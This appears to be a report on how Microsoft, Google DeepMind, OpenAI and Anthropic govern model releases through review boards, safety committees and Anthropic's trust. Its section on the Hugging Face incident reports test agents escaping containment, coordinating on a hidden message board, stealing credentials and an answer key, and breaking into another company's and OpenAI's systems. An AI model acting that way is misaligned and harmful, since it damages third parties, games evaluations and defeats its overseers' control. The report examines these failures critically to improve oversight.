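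The episode also exposed a weakness in the joint board's design. Microsoft controlled Bing and had a copy of the model, so it could start a test without any action by the board. A technical lock, such as requiring a code from the board to connect a new model to a public product, would have made the agreement much harder to ignore or forget.

OpenAI's directors did not hear about the test promptly either. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, wrote that one director learned of it from an employee just after a long board meeting at which Sam Altman had not mentioned it. Piedmont Exedra reported that Musk's lawyers also alleged at the trial that Altman had released a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review. OpenAI later formed its Safety and Security Committee, which has the power to delay releases.

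### DeepMind's missing ethics board

DeepMind was an independent company in London until Google bought it in January 2014. Its founders wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work, and they worried about who would control it. Efrati (2014) reported in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board to prevent abuse of the technology.

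The promise may have gone much further than an ordinary advisory board. 9to5Google, summarising a later investigation by The Economist's magazine 1843, described a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which would give an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind ever built. All three of DeepMind's founders were rumoured to be members. If these reports are right, DeepMind had negotiated a legal right over its most important future product, a much stronger position than Microsoft's reviewers have.

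The public never saw how the board worked. In January 2016 a reporter asked DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, whether the company would publish any information about it. Hassabis replied that the board had convened and was "progressing very well", but called it an internal board. A year later, The Guardian wrote that DeepMind still refused to name the members or say what they discussed. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk describes a DeepMind safety council meeting that Musk hosted at SpaceX. Musk came away thinking that Google did not intend to let the council limit its power.

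A company can have good reasons to keep its ethics board's discussions private, since members may speak more freely and will probably see trade secrets. Keeping the members' names secret is harder to justify, because outsiders then cannot check whether the members know the subject, or whether they all work for the company they are supposed to restrain.

DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating with Google for a separate legal structure that would give them more independence. One idea was to use a form of organisation common among nonprofits. In April 2021 they told staff that Google had ended the talks, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. DeepMind told The Verge that it had explored different structures over the years and still had "operational autonomy".

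DeepMind's founders had originally sought protection from Google's control, but Fudzilla (2021) reported that Hassabis had told staff an ethics board made up mainly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work. The board, Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, included Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who had moved to Google. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, was about to join it.

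Google had a legitimate interest in refusing. It had paid more than $500 million for DeepMind and was funding expensive research, and few owners would let a subsidiary keep its most valuable invention. DeepMind had the most bargaining power before the sale. Once Google owned the company and paid for its computers, the founders had little to offer in return for independence.

### Who approves a Gemini release today

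Google now describes four bodies that help oversee DeepMind's work, two in Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* and two in Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026).

| Body | Who leads it or belongs to it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Lila Ibrahim and Helen King, DeepMind's vice president for responsibility, chair it | Checks research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI principles, and advises teams |
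| AGI Safety Council | Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, leads it | Works on extreme risks from future AGI |
| Launch Review forum | Google does not name the members | Approves the release of models |
| AGI Futures Council | Senior Google managers and directors of its parent company, Alphabet | Advises on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI |

Only the Launch Review forum has a stated power to approve a release. The AGI Futures Council has the most senior members, but it can only make recommendations.

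Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), whose current version dates from April, sets out the rules for dangerous capabilities. Google tests whether a new model has reached a "critical capability level", a point at which it could add to the risk of severe harm without safeguards. One such level is the ability to give people with modest resources enough help with biological or chemical weapons to cause severe harm. If a model reaches one of these levels, staff develop safeguards, try to break them and estimate the remaining risk. They also write a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to release.

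Google may release the model to the public only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk. Reviewers can consider how many people will have access and whether other companies already offer similar models with weaker protection. Considering other companies' models makes sense for a single release, because releasing a dangerous capability adds less risk if it is already widely available. But if every company reasoned this way, the least careful one could set the standard for all of them.

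The framework also covers small trials like the one in India. Google can skip the usual capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the governance function has found the remaining risk acceptable. This is a sensible compromise, since a full review of every small trial would be slow. The reviewers, rather than the team that wants to run the trial, decide whether to make an exception.

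It is less clear who these reviewers are. The February 2025 version of the framework named the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council among the bodies that could approve a plan for a model close to a dangerous level. The 2026 version names no council. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a researcher at GovAI, an AI policy institute, criticised Google for not specifying who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. The *Progress Report* partly addresses this by naming the Launch Review forum, but it does not explain how someone overruled there could appeal.

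Google's record on publishing its reviews is mixed. In late March 2025 it launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a safety report. Fortune (2025) called this an apparent violation of promises Google had made to the American government and at an international summit. Google said the release was experimental, and it published a short report about three weeks later. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published with that model's launch in November, explained how Google had tested the model against its capability levels and why it considered the release safe. Google had also given the UK AI Security Institute early access and obtained assessments from several independent firms.

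### The case for and against insiders

Employees can examine a product far more closely than most outsiders can, and no outside board could match that level of detail on 2,500 products a year. When Microsoft was preparing its image generator MAI-Image-1, its testers first ran the model without safety filters to see what it would produce. Later they noticed that a request for people jumping on a trampoline might produce pictures of children, even though the user had not asked for children. They made the filters stricter, although this would block some harmless images.

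Internal reviewers also hear about problems early, partly because a product team may be more willing to discuss a flaw with colleagues than with outsiders who might publish it. The company and its reviewers mostly both want ordinary faults fixed, since nobody at Microsoft benefits if Copilot Health gives bad advice about a blood clot.

Internal review is hardest when it threatens something the company's leaders badly want. Kevin Scott, a senior AI executive at Microsoft, also helps lead the council that oversees the responsible use of AI. The council has real authority because Scott can make engineers follow its rules, but this also puts one of the people responsible for AI's success in charge of the people who might slow it down. Ibrahim has a similar double role at DeepMind. Reviewers depend on such executives for their budgets, promotions and jobs. Campbell left OpenAI after it decided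 to dissolve the team that was preparing for AGI.

Microsoft's refusal to sell face recognition to the police in California shows that internal review can cost a company business. But one police contract is a small loss for Microsoft, and delaying a flagship model while competitors release theirs would be much harder. Neither Microsoft nor Google has published enough about rejected or delayed models to show how its reviewers handle that kind of pressure.

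Companies can make insiders more independent without losing their knowledge by letting the head of safety review report directly to the board of directors and forbidding executives from dismissing that person without the board's consent. Microsoft's reviewers already have a route to a board committee, though the company describes the route's purpose as giving directors "visibility into progress" rather than hearing appeals. Microsoft has also updated its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI.

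Outside testers can also find problems that employees missed or were reluctant to raise. Over the past year Microsoft worked with ten firms on general AI risks, and with eight firms and government institutes on severe dangers such as biological weapons. Like outside boards, though, these testers can examine only what the company shows them. None of these measures would have revealed the test in India, which the public learned about eighteen months later because a former employee talked to a journalist.

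## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee is a small group of directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's for-profit company. It can delay or stop the release of the company's AI models. Unlike the review councils at Microsoft and Google DeepMind, which answer to executives, the committee answers to a board. OpenAI has promised two state attorneys general that it will preserve the committee's powers. OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, six months after its directors dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive.

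### The dismissal of November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory with the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. It later added a for-profit arm to raise money, and Microsoft invested billions of dollars in it. The nonprofit's board kept full legal control. Its directors owed their duty to the mission, and investors could not vote them out.

On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo supported the decision. The other two directors were Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The complaints were mainly about Altman's honesty rather than any one product, though one director had also learned from an employee about the GPT-4 test in India that bypassed the Deployment Safety Board.

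Microsoft quickly offered Altman and Brockman jobs running a new AI laboratory and said that OpenAI's staff could join them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever signed it too, although he had voted to dismiss Altman. Many employees also had money at stake, because investors had been planning to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. By the night of 21 November, the directors had agreed to bring Altman back. Of the four who had voted to dismiss him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

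The directors had the legal right to do what they did, and no court overruled them. But OpenAI's value lay in its researchers, who could resign, and in computers that Microsoft supplied. If the directors had refused to give way, they might have kept control of a company with hardly any staff. They had also explained little in public, so employees had no particular reason to take their side.

Legal control still gave the board some leverage, because Altman could not return without its agreement. The departing directors used this leverage to obtain an outside investigation and to keep him off the new board at first. He rejoined the board in March 2024, after the investigation.

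Altman's conduct is still disputed. Testifying in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026, he spoke of "a breakdown of trust" but denied trying to deceive the board, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Piedmont Exedra reported that three witnesses at the trial, including a director who had voted for his dismissal, suggested that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission. In a law review article on the governance of AI start-ups, Fan and Nguyen describe the events at OpenAI as a "management coup" and propose that corporate law require such companies to have an AI safety committee on the board.

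A safety committee that can delay a model gives directors a less drastic option than dismissing the chief executive. Employees keep their jobs and most of the value of their shares during a delay of a few weeks, so they are much less likely to revolt over it.

### From advice to a power of delay

OpenAI (2024) announced the committee on 28 May 2024, with Altman as a member. The other directors on it were Bret Taylor, who led it, D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Five senior employees also joined, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and preparedness. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes.

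OpenAI was under pressure at the time. Jan Leike, who had helped lead its research on controlling very advanced AI, had just resigned, writing that his team had been "sailing against the wind". SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that some observers expected little independent oversight from a panel made up entirely of insiders. Altman would have been judging safety plans he was responsible for as chief executive, alongside five people who worked for him. OpenAI did promise to consult outside experts, including two former cybersecurity officials.

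On 16 September 2024, after the 90-day review, OpenAI made the committee an independent body of the board. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became the committee's chair. He had joined OpenAI's board that August. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman left the committee and that it could now delay launches, whereas before it could only make recommendations.

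OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) states that company leaders would brief the new committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. The committee would also receive regular technical reports, including on models already in use, and talk regularly to the safety and security teams. It would approve a new framework setting out what a model must achieve before launch.

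The announcement left some doubt about who could stop a model's release, because it gave the committee oversight of launches "along with the full board", which still included Altman. The committee had also lost its five OpenAI employees, who knew the models well but could hardly be independent of management, leaving Kolter as its only AI researcher.

### The agreements with two attorneys general

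In 2024 OpenAI was planning a new corporate structure that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where its nonprofit is incorporated, could object to the plan because American states supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, also represents a charity's intended beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity.

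Jennings began a review in October 2024 and hired an outside law firm and financial adviser. Under pressure from her and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI dropped the original plan in 2025 in favor of creating a public benefit corporation (PBC) that the nonprofit would control. The two attorneys general agreed in October 2025 not to object, in return for a list of commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out these commitments, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarizes them.

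One commitment requires the PBC's directors to consider only the mission in safety and security decisions. It covers every decision that members of the Safety and Security Committee make in that role, which makes it harder for the other directors to treat one as an ordinary business matter. But the mission is broad enough that a director could argue for releasing a risky model quickly because the public would benefit sooner, or because a less careful competitor might otherwise take the lead. The commitment does not rule out either argument, since neither relies on profit.

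The committee's strongest power is to stop a release. It can do this, or demand additional safeguards, even if the model is within the risk limits in OpenAI's own safety framework. OpenAI also agreed that the nonprofit and the PBC would sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI must send the contract to California's attorney general and give advance notice of any important change to the committee's authority.

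The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but cannot be a director of the PBC. The chair can observe every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees, without a vote, and must receive the same information as the PBC's directors. This keeps Kolter well informed without giving him a duty to the PBC's shareholders. OpenAI also agreed that within a year at least one more director would serve only on the nonprofit's board.

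The PBC must give the nonprofit the staff, technology and other support it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. This would be a strong right if the two boards were separate, but almost the same people sit on both. The clause sets no minimum budget or staff size for the committee.

The PBC must report publicly at least once a year on its progress toward the mission. Its senior staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and some of the nonprofit's directors must be available twice a year. At these meetings, the state can ask questions that OpenAI would not answer publicly. If OpenAI breaks the agreement, Bonta's office can go to court in San Francisco. OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's consent.

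*The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that Kolter told the Associated Press the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. The agreements still made a difference, because weakening the committee now requires notifying a public official, who can object. Previously, the committee's powers rested on the board's own decision of September 2024, which the board could have reversed without telling anyone.

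### How a release reaches the committee

OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, was the first release that OpenAI publicly said the committee had reviewed. OpenAI staff tested the model for dangerous capabilities, and the internal Safety Advisory Group examined such results. OpenAI had announced the group in December 2023, in the first version of its Preparedness Framework. The group can only advise. It includes experts from across the company and has a fast-track process for emergencies.

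OpenAI rated the preview version of o1 as "medium" risk, the highest rating at which its rules then allowed a release. Management decided whether to launch. The Safety and Security Committee reviewed the criteria OpenAI had used and the results of the safety evaluations, and the full board also reviewed the safety assessment.

The preview came out on 12 September 2024, three days before the board resolution that set out the committee's new powers was dated. The committee could probably only give advice if it finished its review before the launch, but the full board could have intervened.

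A major model released today would follow much the same path, except that the committee has more power at the end. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a deputy decides whether to go ahead. Managers then brief the committee, which can ask for more information, require new safeguards or halt the release. The nonprofit's full board has the highest authority because it appoints and can remove the PBC's directors, who oversee the chief executive.

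Some important details of this process are not public. OpenAI (2025) described the committee as overseeing "major model releases", but it is unclear who decides which releases count as major. It is also unclear whether OpenAI must wait for the committee's approval or may proceed if the committee has not objected in time, though the phrase "approval right" suggests that it must wait. OpenAI has not published the contract, which would settle that question, or the 2024 resolution, which might explain whether the full board can overrule the committee.

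In early September 2026, OpenAI's rulebook, the Preparedness Framework, still dated from April 2025, before the restructuring. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), the framework reflected neither the split between the nonprofit and the PBC nor the committee's power to demand safeguards and stop a release.

### Kolter's testimony

In the interview of November 2025, Kolter would not say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential. On 12 May 2026, as a witness for OpenAI in *Musk v. Altman*, he testified that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". It had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He said that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

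Kolter's testimony is better evidence than most companies offer about their oversight bodies, because he was under oath and Musk's lawyers could question him. But he also had reasons to present OpenAI favourably, as one of its directors and a defence witness. He told the jury that about 200 people at OpenAI worked on safety and that he had not seen the company put profit first. The jury did not have to decide whether he was right, because it found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case.

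Kolter's testimony shows that the committee has delayed model releases. But outsiders do not know which models it delayed, why, or for how long, so they cannot tell whether it prevented a serious danger or just asked for another week of tests. They also do not know how many releases it has reviewed.

Management appears to have accepted both formal requests. The threat of a halt may be the reason, which would mean the power works well without being used openly. The committee may also have asked only for delays that managers could easily tolerate. A better test would be whether the committee could stop a launch that Altman badly wanted, but there is no public evidence that it has refused one.

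Delays caused by questions may matter as much as formal ones. A committee member who is unsure about a test result can ask for more data without first persuading colleagues that the model is dangerous. Managers may also find a request for data easier to accept than an accusation of recklessness.

### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a restricted environment and broken into the systems of at least one other company. The main victim was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The models were working as agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. In a letter to OpenAI from several states, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) described the intrusion as an attempt to cheat on the test by stealing an answer key.

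About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 took part in the attack. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole internal credentials and copied several private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own research systems.

Not For Private Gain pieced together what OpenAI knew from the company's reports, conference talks and news coverage:

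| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 12 May | Agents communicate on an improvised message board inside OpenAI's systems. A team notices some of this activity in May but does not understand its significance. |
| 27 June | Staff link suspicious activity to the evaluation but advise that they do not need to stop it. |
| 4 July | The agents crash an internal server. OpenAI rebuilds it, which also erases the message board. |
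| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations. The agents find another way to communicate and later attack Hugging Face over a weekend. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses the attack, which it also reports to law enforcement. |
| 21 July | OpenAI reveals that its models were responsible. |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report. The research groups METR and Redwood Research publish an independent investigation. |

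OpenAI therefore had warning signs for about two months before the attack. The decision of 27 June is the hardest to defend, because by then staff had linked the suspicious activity to the evaluation. Restarting the tests on 7 July was also risky, since the agents had just brought down a server. OpenAI has also acknowledged that it was not running its tools for monitoring models' reasoning on these evaluations.

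The pattern is easier to see in hindsight. Different teams saw different parts of the problem, and agents often behave oddly in tests without attacking anyone. Anthropic and Meta have also had incidents in which models got into other organisations' systems. Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it called the incident a possible "warning shot" about losing control of AI and gave outside investigators access.

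OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation, but has not said whether anyone told its members about the message board, the June decision or the server crash. If nobody did, the committee lacked the information it needed to intervene. If its members were told, they share responsibility for letting the tests continue and would be overseeing an inquiry into their own decisions.

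The committee is best known for its work just before releases, and the incident happened much earlier, during testing. Both agreements give the committee authority over the development of models as well as their deployment, so it could have required better containment or monitoring. But OpenAI has not described any rule that would have required staff to alert the committee when agents began behaving suspiciously. Such a rule could list specific events, such as a model reaching the internet without permission, and require staff to report them to Kolter within a day.

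In August, OpenAI paused part of its work on Astra, its next major model, until it could meet stricter security requirements, and it promised to update the Preparedness Framework. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model was the first to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity. At that level a model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

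Not For Private Gain gave OpenAI some credit for these measures but criticised their timing. The framework was supposed to set out the safeguards for a critical model before one existed, but OpenAI had to work them out while Astra was already in training. The committee is meant to oversee this kind of planning, so it is fair to criticise the committee as well as management.

### Is the committee independent enough?

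The most common complaint is that the nonprofit and the PBC have nearly the same directors. In the summer of 2026, nine of the nonprofit's ten directors also sat on the PBC's board. They included D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, three of the four directors whom OpenAI named to the committee in September 2024. The fourth, Kolter, was not on the PBC's board. Directors who sit on both boards must consider only the mission when they deal with safety, but on most other subjects they also have to weigh shareholders' interests. They may find it difficult to disregard a public share offering in safety decisions while they are also planning it.

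Some directors also do business with OpenAI. D'Angelo runs Quora, whose chatbot platform Poe is a major customer. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign page published a year after the agreements, he also holds shares in the chip company Cerebras, which has a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. This doesn't prove that a business interest has affected any of his safety decisions. But a customer may gain from getting a better model sooner, and a supplier from faster growth, so critics have reason to ask how the committee handles such conflicts. The memorandum requires annual training for directors who serve on both boards.

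One advantage of having the same people on both boards is that they hear about the company's plans early. A nonprofit board of complete outsiders might have legal control but very little information, as the directors did in 2023. The agreements combine a separate chair with members who know the business, which is meant to provide the benefits of both separation and overlap. This could work if the separate directors have enough support and votes.

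The committee is weak on staff support. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had hired anyone to help them oversee the PBC, although it had hired people to make grants. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode, a sharp critic of OpenAI, said in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter's committee, particularly if it could hire staff.

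At the Musk trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research. He replied that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The coalition took this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders do not think of the nonprofit as an overseer. That may read too much into an answer about research staff, but Taylor's description left out the nonprofit's most important power over the company.

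Many of the roughly 200 safety employees Kolter mentioned could answer the committee's questions, but they depend on OpenAI's management for their jobs, and the company has been reorganising them. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Even two or three technical staff who worked only for the committee could check raw test results and tell Kolter what the executives' briefing had left out.

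The committee also relies on employees being willing to speak up. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the committee and the Safety Advisory Group in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They said they had followed the company's rules for working with outside experts as they understood them, denied leaking information about a new model design to the press, and warned that former colleagues were now afraid to raise concerns.

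The letter gives only the researchers' side, and OpenAI may have had good reasons for the dismissals. The committee would still have reason to investigate, because frightened employees are less likely to report the next suspicious message board. The researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, which would be an easy way to reduce that fear.

Secrecy makes most of these disputes harder to resolve. The Not For Private Gain coalition welcomed the mission-only rule in November 2025, but ten months later it still did not know how OpenAI defined "safety and security". It therefore could not tell which decisions the committee could block, or whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. OpenAI could publish the terms of the approval right without revealing anything about how its models work.

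### Christiano's appointment and the missing report

On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human intentions from 2017 to 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will take no part in matters involving OpenAI or in any model evaluations. He can observe the PBC's board meetings but cannot vote.

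About six weeks before the deadline, Christiano's arrival met the requirement for a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board. The *OpenAI Report Card* suggested the appointment looked like a public relations move during a scandal. OpenAI may well have wanted good publicity, but it could have found a much less demanding director. Christiano takes the possibility of an AI catastrophe seriously and has the technical knowledge to question a test result.

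The committee now has two AI researchers, Kolter and Christiano, and neither has a duty to the PBC's shareholders. But if D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman are all still members, directors who sit on both boards outnumber them three to two. To stop a release, Kolter and Christiano would need to persuade at least one of the three, assuming the committee decides by simple majority.

OpenAI has made other changes since the incident. In September it disclosed several more safety incidents and set up a process for reporting them. In November it let outside assessors begin working inside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the same month, describes containing models during research, closely monitoring those that staff use internally, and safeguarding public releases. These measures address the weaknesses the agents exploited, but they do not give the committee its own staff.

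California's attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face incident. His office may be able to find out what the committee knew, since it is a party to the agreement that protects the committee's powers. In October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The first annual report on the company's mission could have answered some of these questions. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had not published it by early September 2026. It still appeared to be unpublished in early December, more than a year after the restructuring. The memorandum requires a report "at least annually" but gives no exact date, so OpenAI may argue that a report covering its first full year is not yet late.

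The coalition wants the report to explain when the committee has used its powers, what staff and money it has, and how it learned of the events that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has no obligation to include any of this. The memorandum requires the report to demonstrate progress toward the mission, which the company could do without mentioning the committee.

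## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate legal body that elects most of Anthropic's directors. It has places for five trustees, who should have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic set up the trust in 2023, hoping that directors elected by these trustees would consider the public as well as shareholders when making important decisions about AI.

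Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has to act through the directors it elects, whereas OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release directly. The trust has had the right to elect a majority of Anthropic's board since February 2026. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, its seven co-founders received a majority of the general shareholder vote, so the founders and the trust now each control part of the board.

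### How the trust works

Anthropic argued in 2023 that making directors answer only to shareholders is a poor fit for AI, because AI could greatly help or harm people who have no dealings with the company. Unlike customers and suppliers, these people cannot negotiate for better terms. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh the public interest but gives them little incentive to do so.

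The trust is an attempt to provide the incentive. It holds a single share of a special class, Class T, which pays nothing and carries no vote on general matters but lets the trustees elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. If the trustees thought Anthropic was taking reckless risks, they could replace the directors who tolerated them, and the new majority could order a change of course or dismiss the chief executive.

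Most trusts exist to benefit particular people, such as someone's children. Anthropic's is a "purpose trust", which Delaware law allows, and it has the same purpose as the company, to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who helped design the trust, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the company can enforce it, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. They mention no such right for the public or for a public official. At OpenAI, by contrast, California's attorney general can enforce the agreement on the safety committee.

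The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably suited to their task. The company may refuse in some cases, for instance to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid a clearly unreasonable expense.

Anthropic must also warn the trustees before it takes certain steps that could greatly change the company or its business. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), gives two examples from the version of the charter that Anthropic adopted in September 2026: transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and transferring a majority of the company's shares. The warning gives the trustees time to persuade the directors to stop the step, or to replace directors who will not, but it does not let the trustees forbid the step themselves.

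### The trustees and the release of models

The trustees do not normally vote on whether Anthropic should release a model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic's IPO filing explicitly denies the trustees authority over day-to-day management or strategy.

Executives make that decision, but it is less clear when the board must be involved. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement in the filing that the board make such a decision.

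The one exception is a rule in Anthropic's safety policy that gives the trust, along with the board, a veto when the main argument for going ahead is that the model adds little to existing risk. This veto could become important if competitors release dangerous models first, but the policy is much easier to change than the charter.

Some press coverage has described the trust as more powerful than this. In an article published in German in Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), Theo Francis of the Wall Street Journal wrote that the trust could block important decisions. That seems inconsistent with the filing, unless Francis meant the veto in the safety policy or the trustees' ability to act through directors.

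In 2023, Anthropic expected the trustees to concentrate on extreme events and long-range questions, and it never intended the trust to supervise ordinary business. The trustees might, for example, make sure that the company's leaders had an incentive to test future models for catastrophic risks and protect those models from hostile governments, even if a competitor got to market first.

### A slow start

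The idea dates from 2021, when Anthropic's first major funding agreement provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. In the meantime, Anthropic worked with corporate lawyers and scholars from Yale and Harvard to look for weaknesses in the plan. It then replaced the committee with the trust.

Under the 2023 design, the trustees would at first elect one of five directors, then two, and finally three. Each increase would come when a set time had passed or Anthropic had raised a certain amount of money, and the trustees would elect a majority within four years. Anthropic said it chose a gradual start because a young company often works best when few people have to agree, and because it would have time to correct mistakes. It called the trust an experiment that it was not yet ready to recommend to others.

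The trustees have been slow to use these rights. Jay Kreps, a technology executive who held one of the trust's seats, left the board in May 2026 after about two years. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official and former finance chief at Microsoft and General Motors, held the other two seats. Anthropic did not say who had elected Liddell, but loops worked out by elimination that it was the trust.

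Narasimhan's arrival gave the trust's choices four of the seven seats. Kreps resigned the following month, and his seat was still empty in late October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three elected by shareholders. The shareholders' three were the chief executive, Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president; and the investor Yasmin Razavi. Under the September charter, the chief executive breaks a tie unless he has a conflict of interest. For more than five months, the trust therefore lacked the majority it was entitled to, and Dario Amodei would have prevailed if the board had split along these lines.

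The trustees may have had trouble finding someone suitable. Many people who understand the industry well work for Anthropic's suppliers, customers or rivals, and loops presumed that Kreps had left because of a conflict of interest. Leaving a seat empty does less lasting damage than losing the right to fill it, but a dispute over a dangerous model could easily arise and end in less than five months.

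### The trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a search that took a year:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who became chair
- Jason Matheny, of the research organisation RAND
- Kanika Bahl, of the charity Evidence Action
- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center
- Zach Robinson, of the charitable group Effective Ventures US

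By October 2026 only Shah was left. Christiano had joined OpenAI's safety committee the previous month.

Shah currently serves with Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, says Bernanke joined in July 2026, while Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, says he joined in June. Stubbs joined in October. The fifth seat was still vacant when Anthropic completed its prospectus in November.

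That vacancy arose in August 2026, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Cuéllar is a former justice of the California Supreme Court, and Shah had praised his experience in law and international affairs when Cuéllar became a trustee. That experience also makes him an obvious choice for the executive job, and there is no public evidence that he was lenient with the company as a trustee.

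The move is still a problem for the trust's independence. Trustees hold no financial stake in Anthropic so that they have nothing to gain from pleasing management, but a well-paid job at the company would benefit them considerably. Other trustees now know that such a move is possible. A rule barring trustees from working for Anthropic for a few years after they leave would largely solve this, though it would put off some good candidates.

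### Five classes of shares

In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported, citing two unnamed people, that Anthropic planned to give its founders extra votes to protect them from outside shareholders. A month later, The Information reported, again from unnamed sources, that Anthropic was asking shareholders to approve the plan. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator on 26 October, confirmed the plan.

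Anthropic now has five classes of common stock:

| Class | Who holds it | What holders vote on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, with 49.9% of the total vote between them | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the total vote | No |
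| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Electing and removing four of the seven directors | No |

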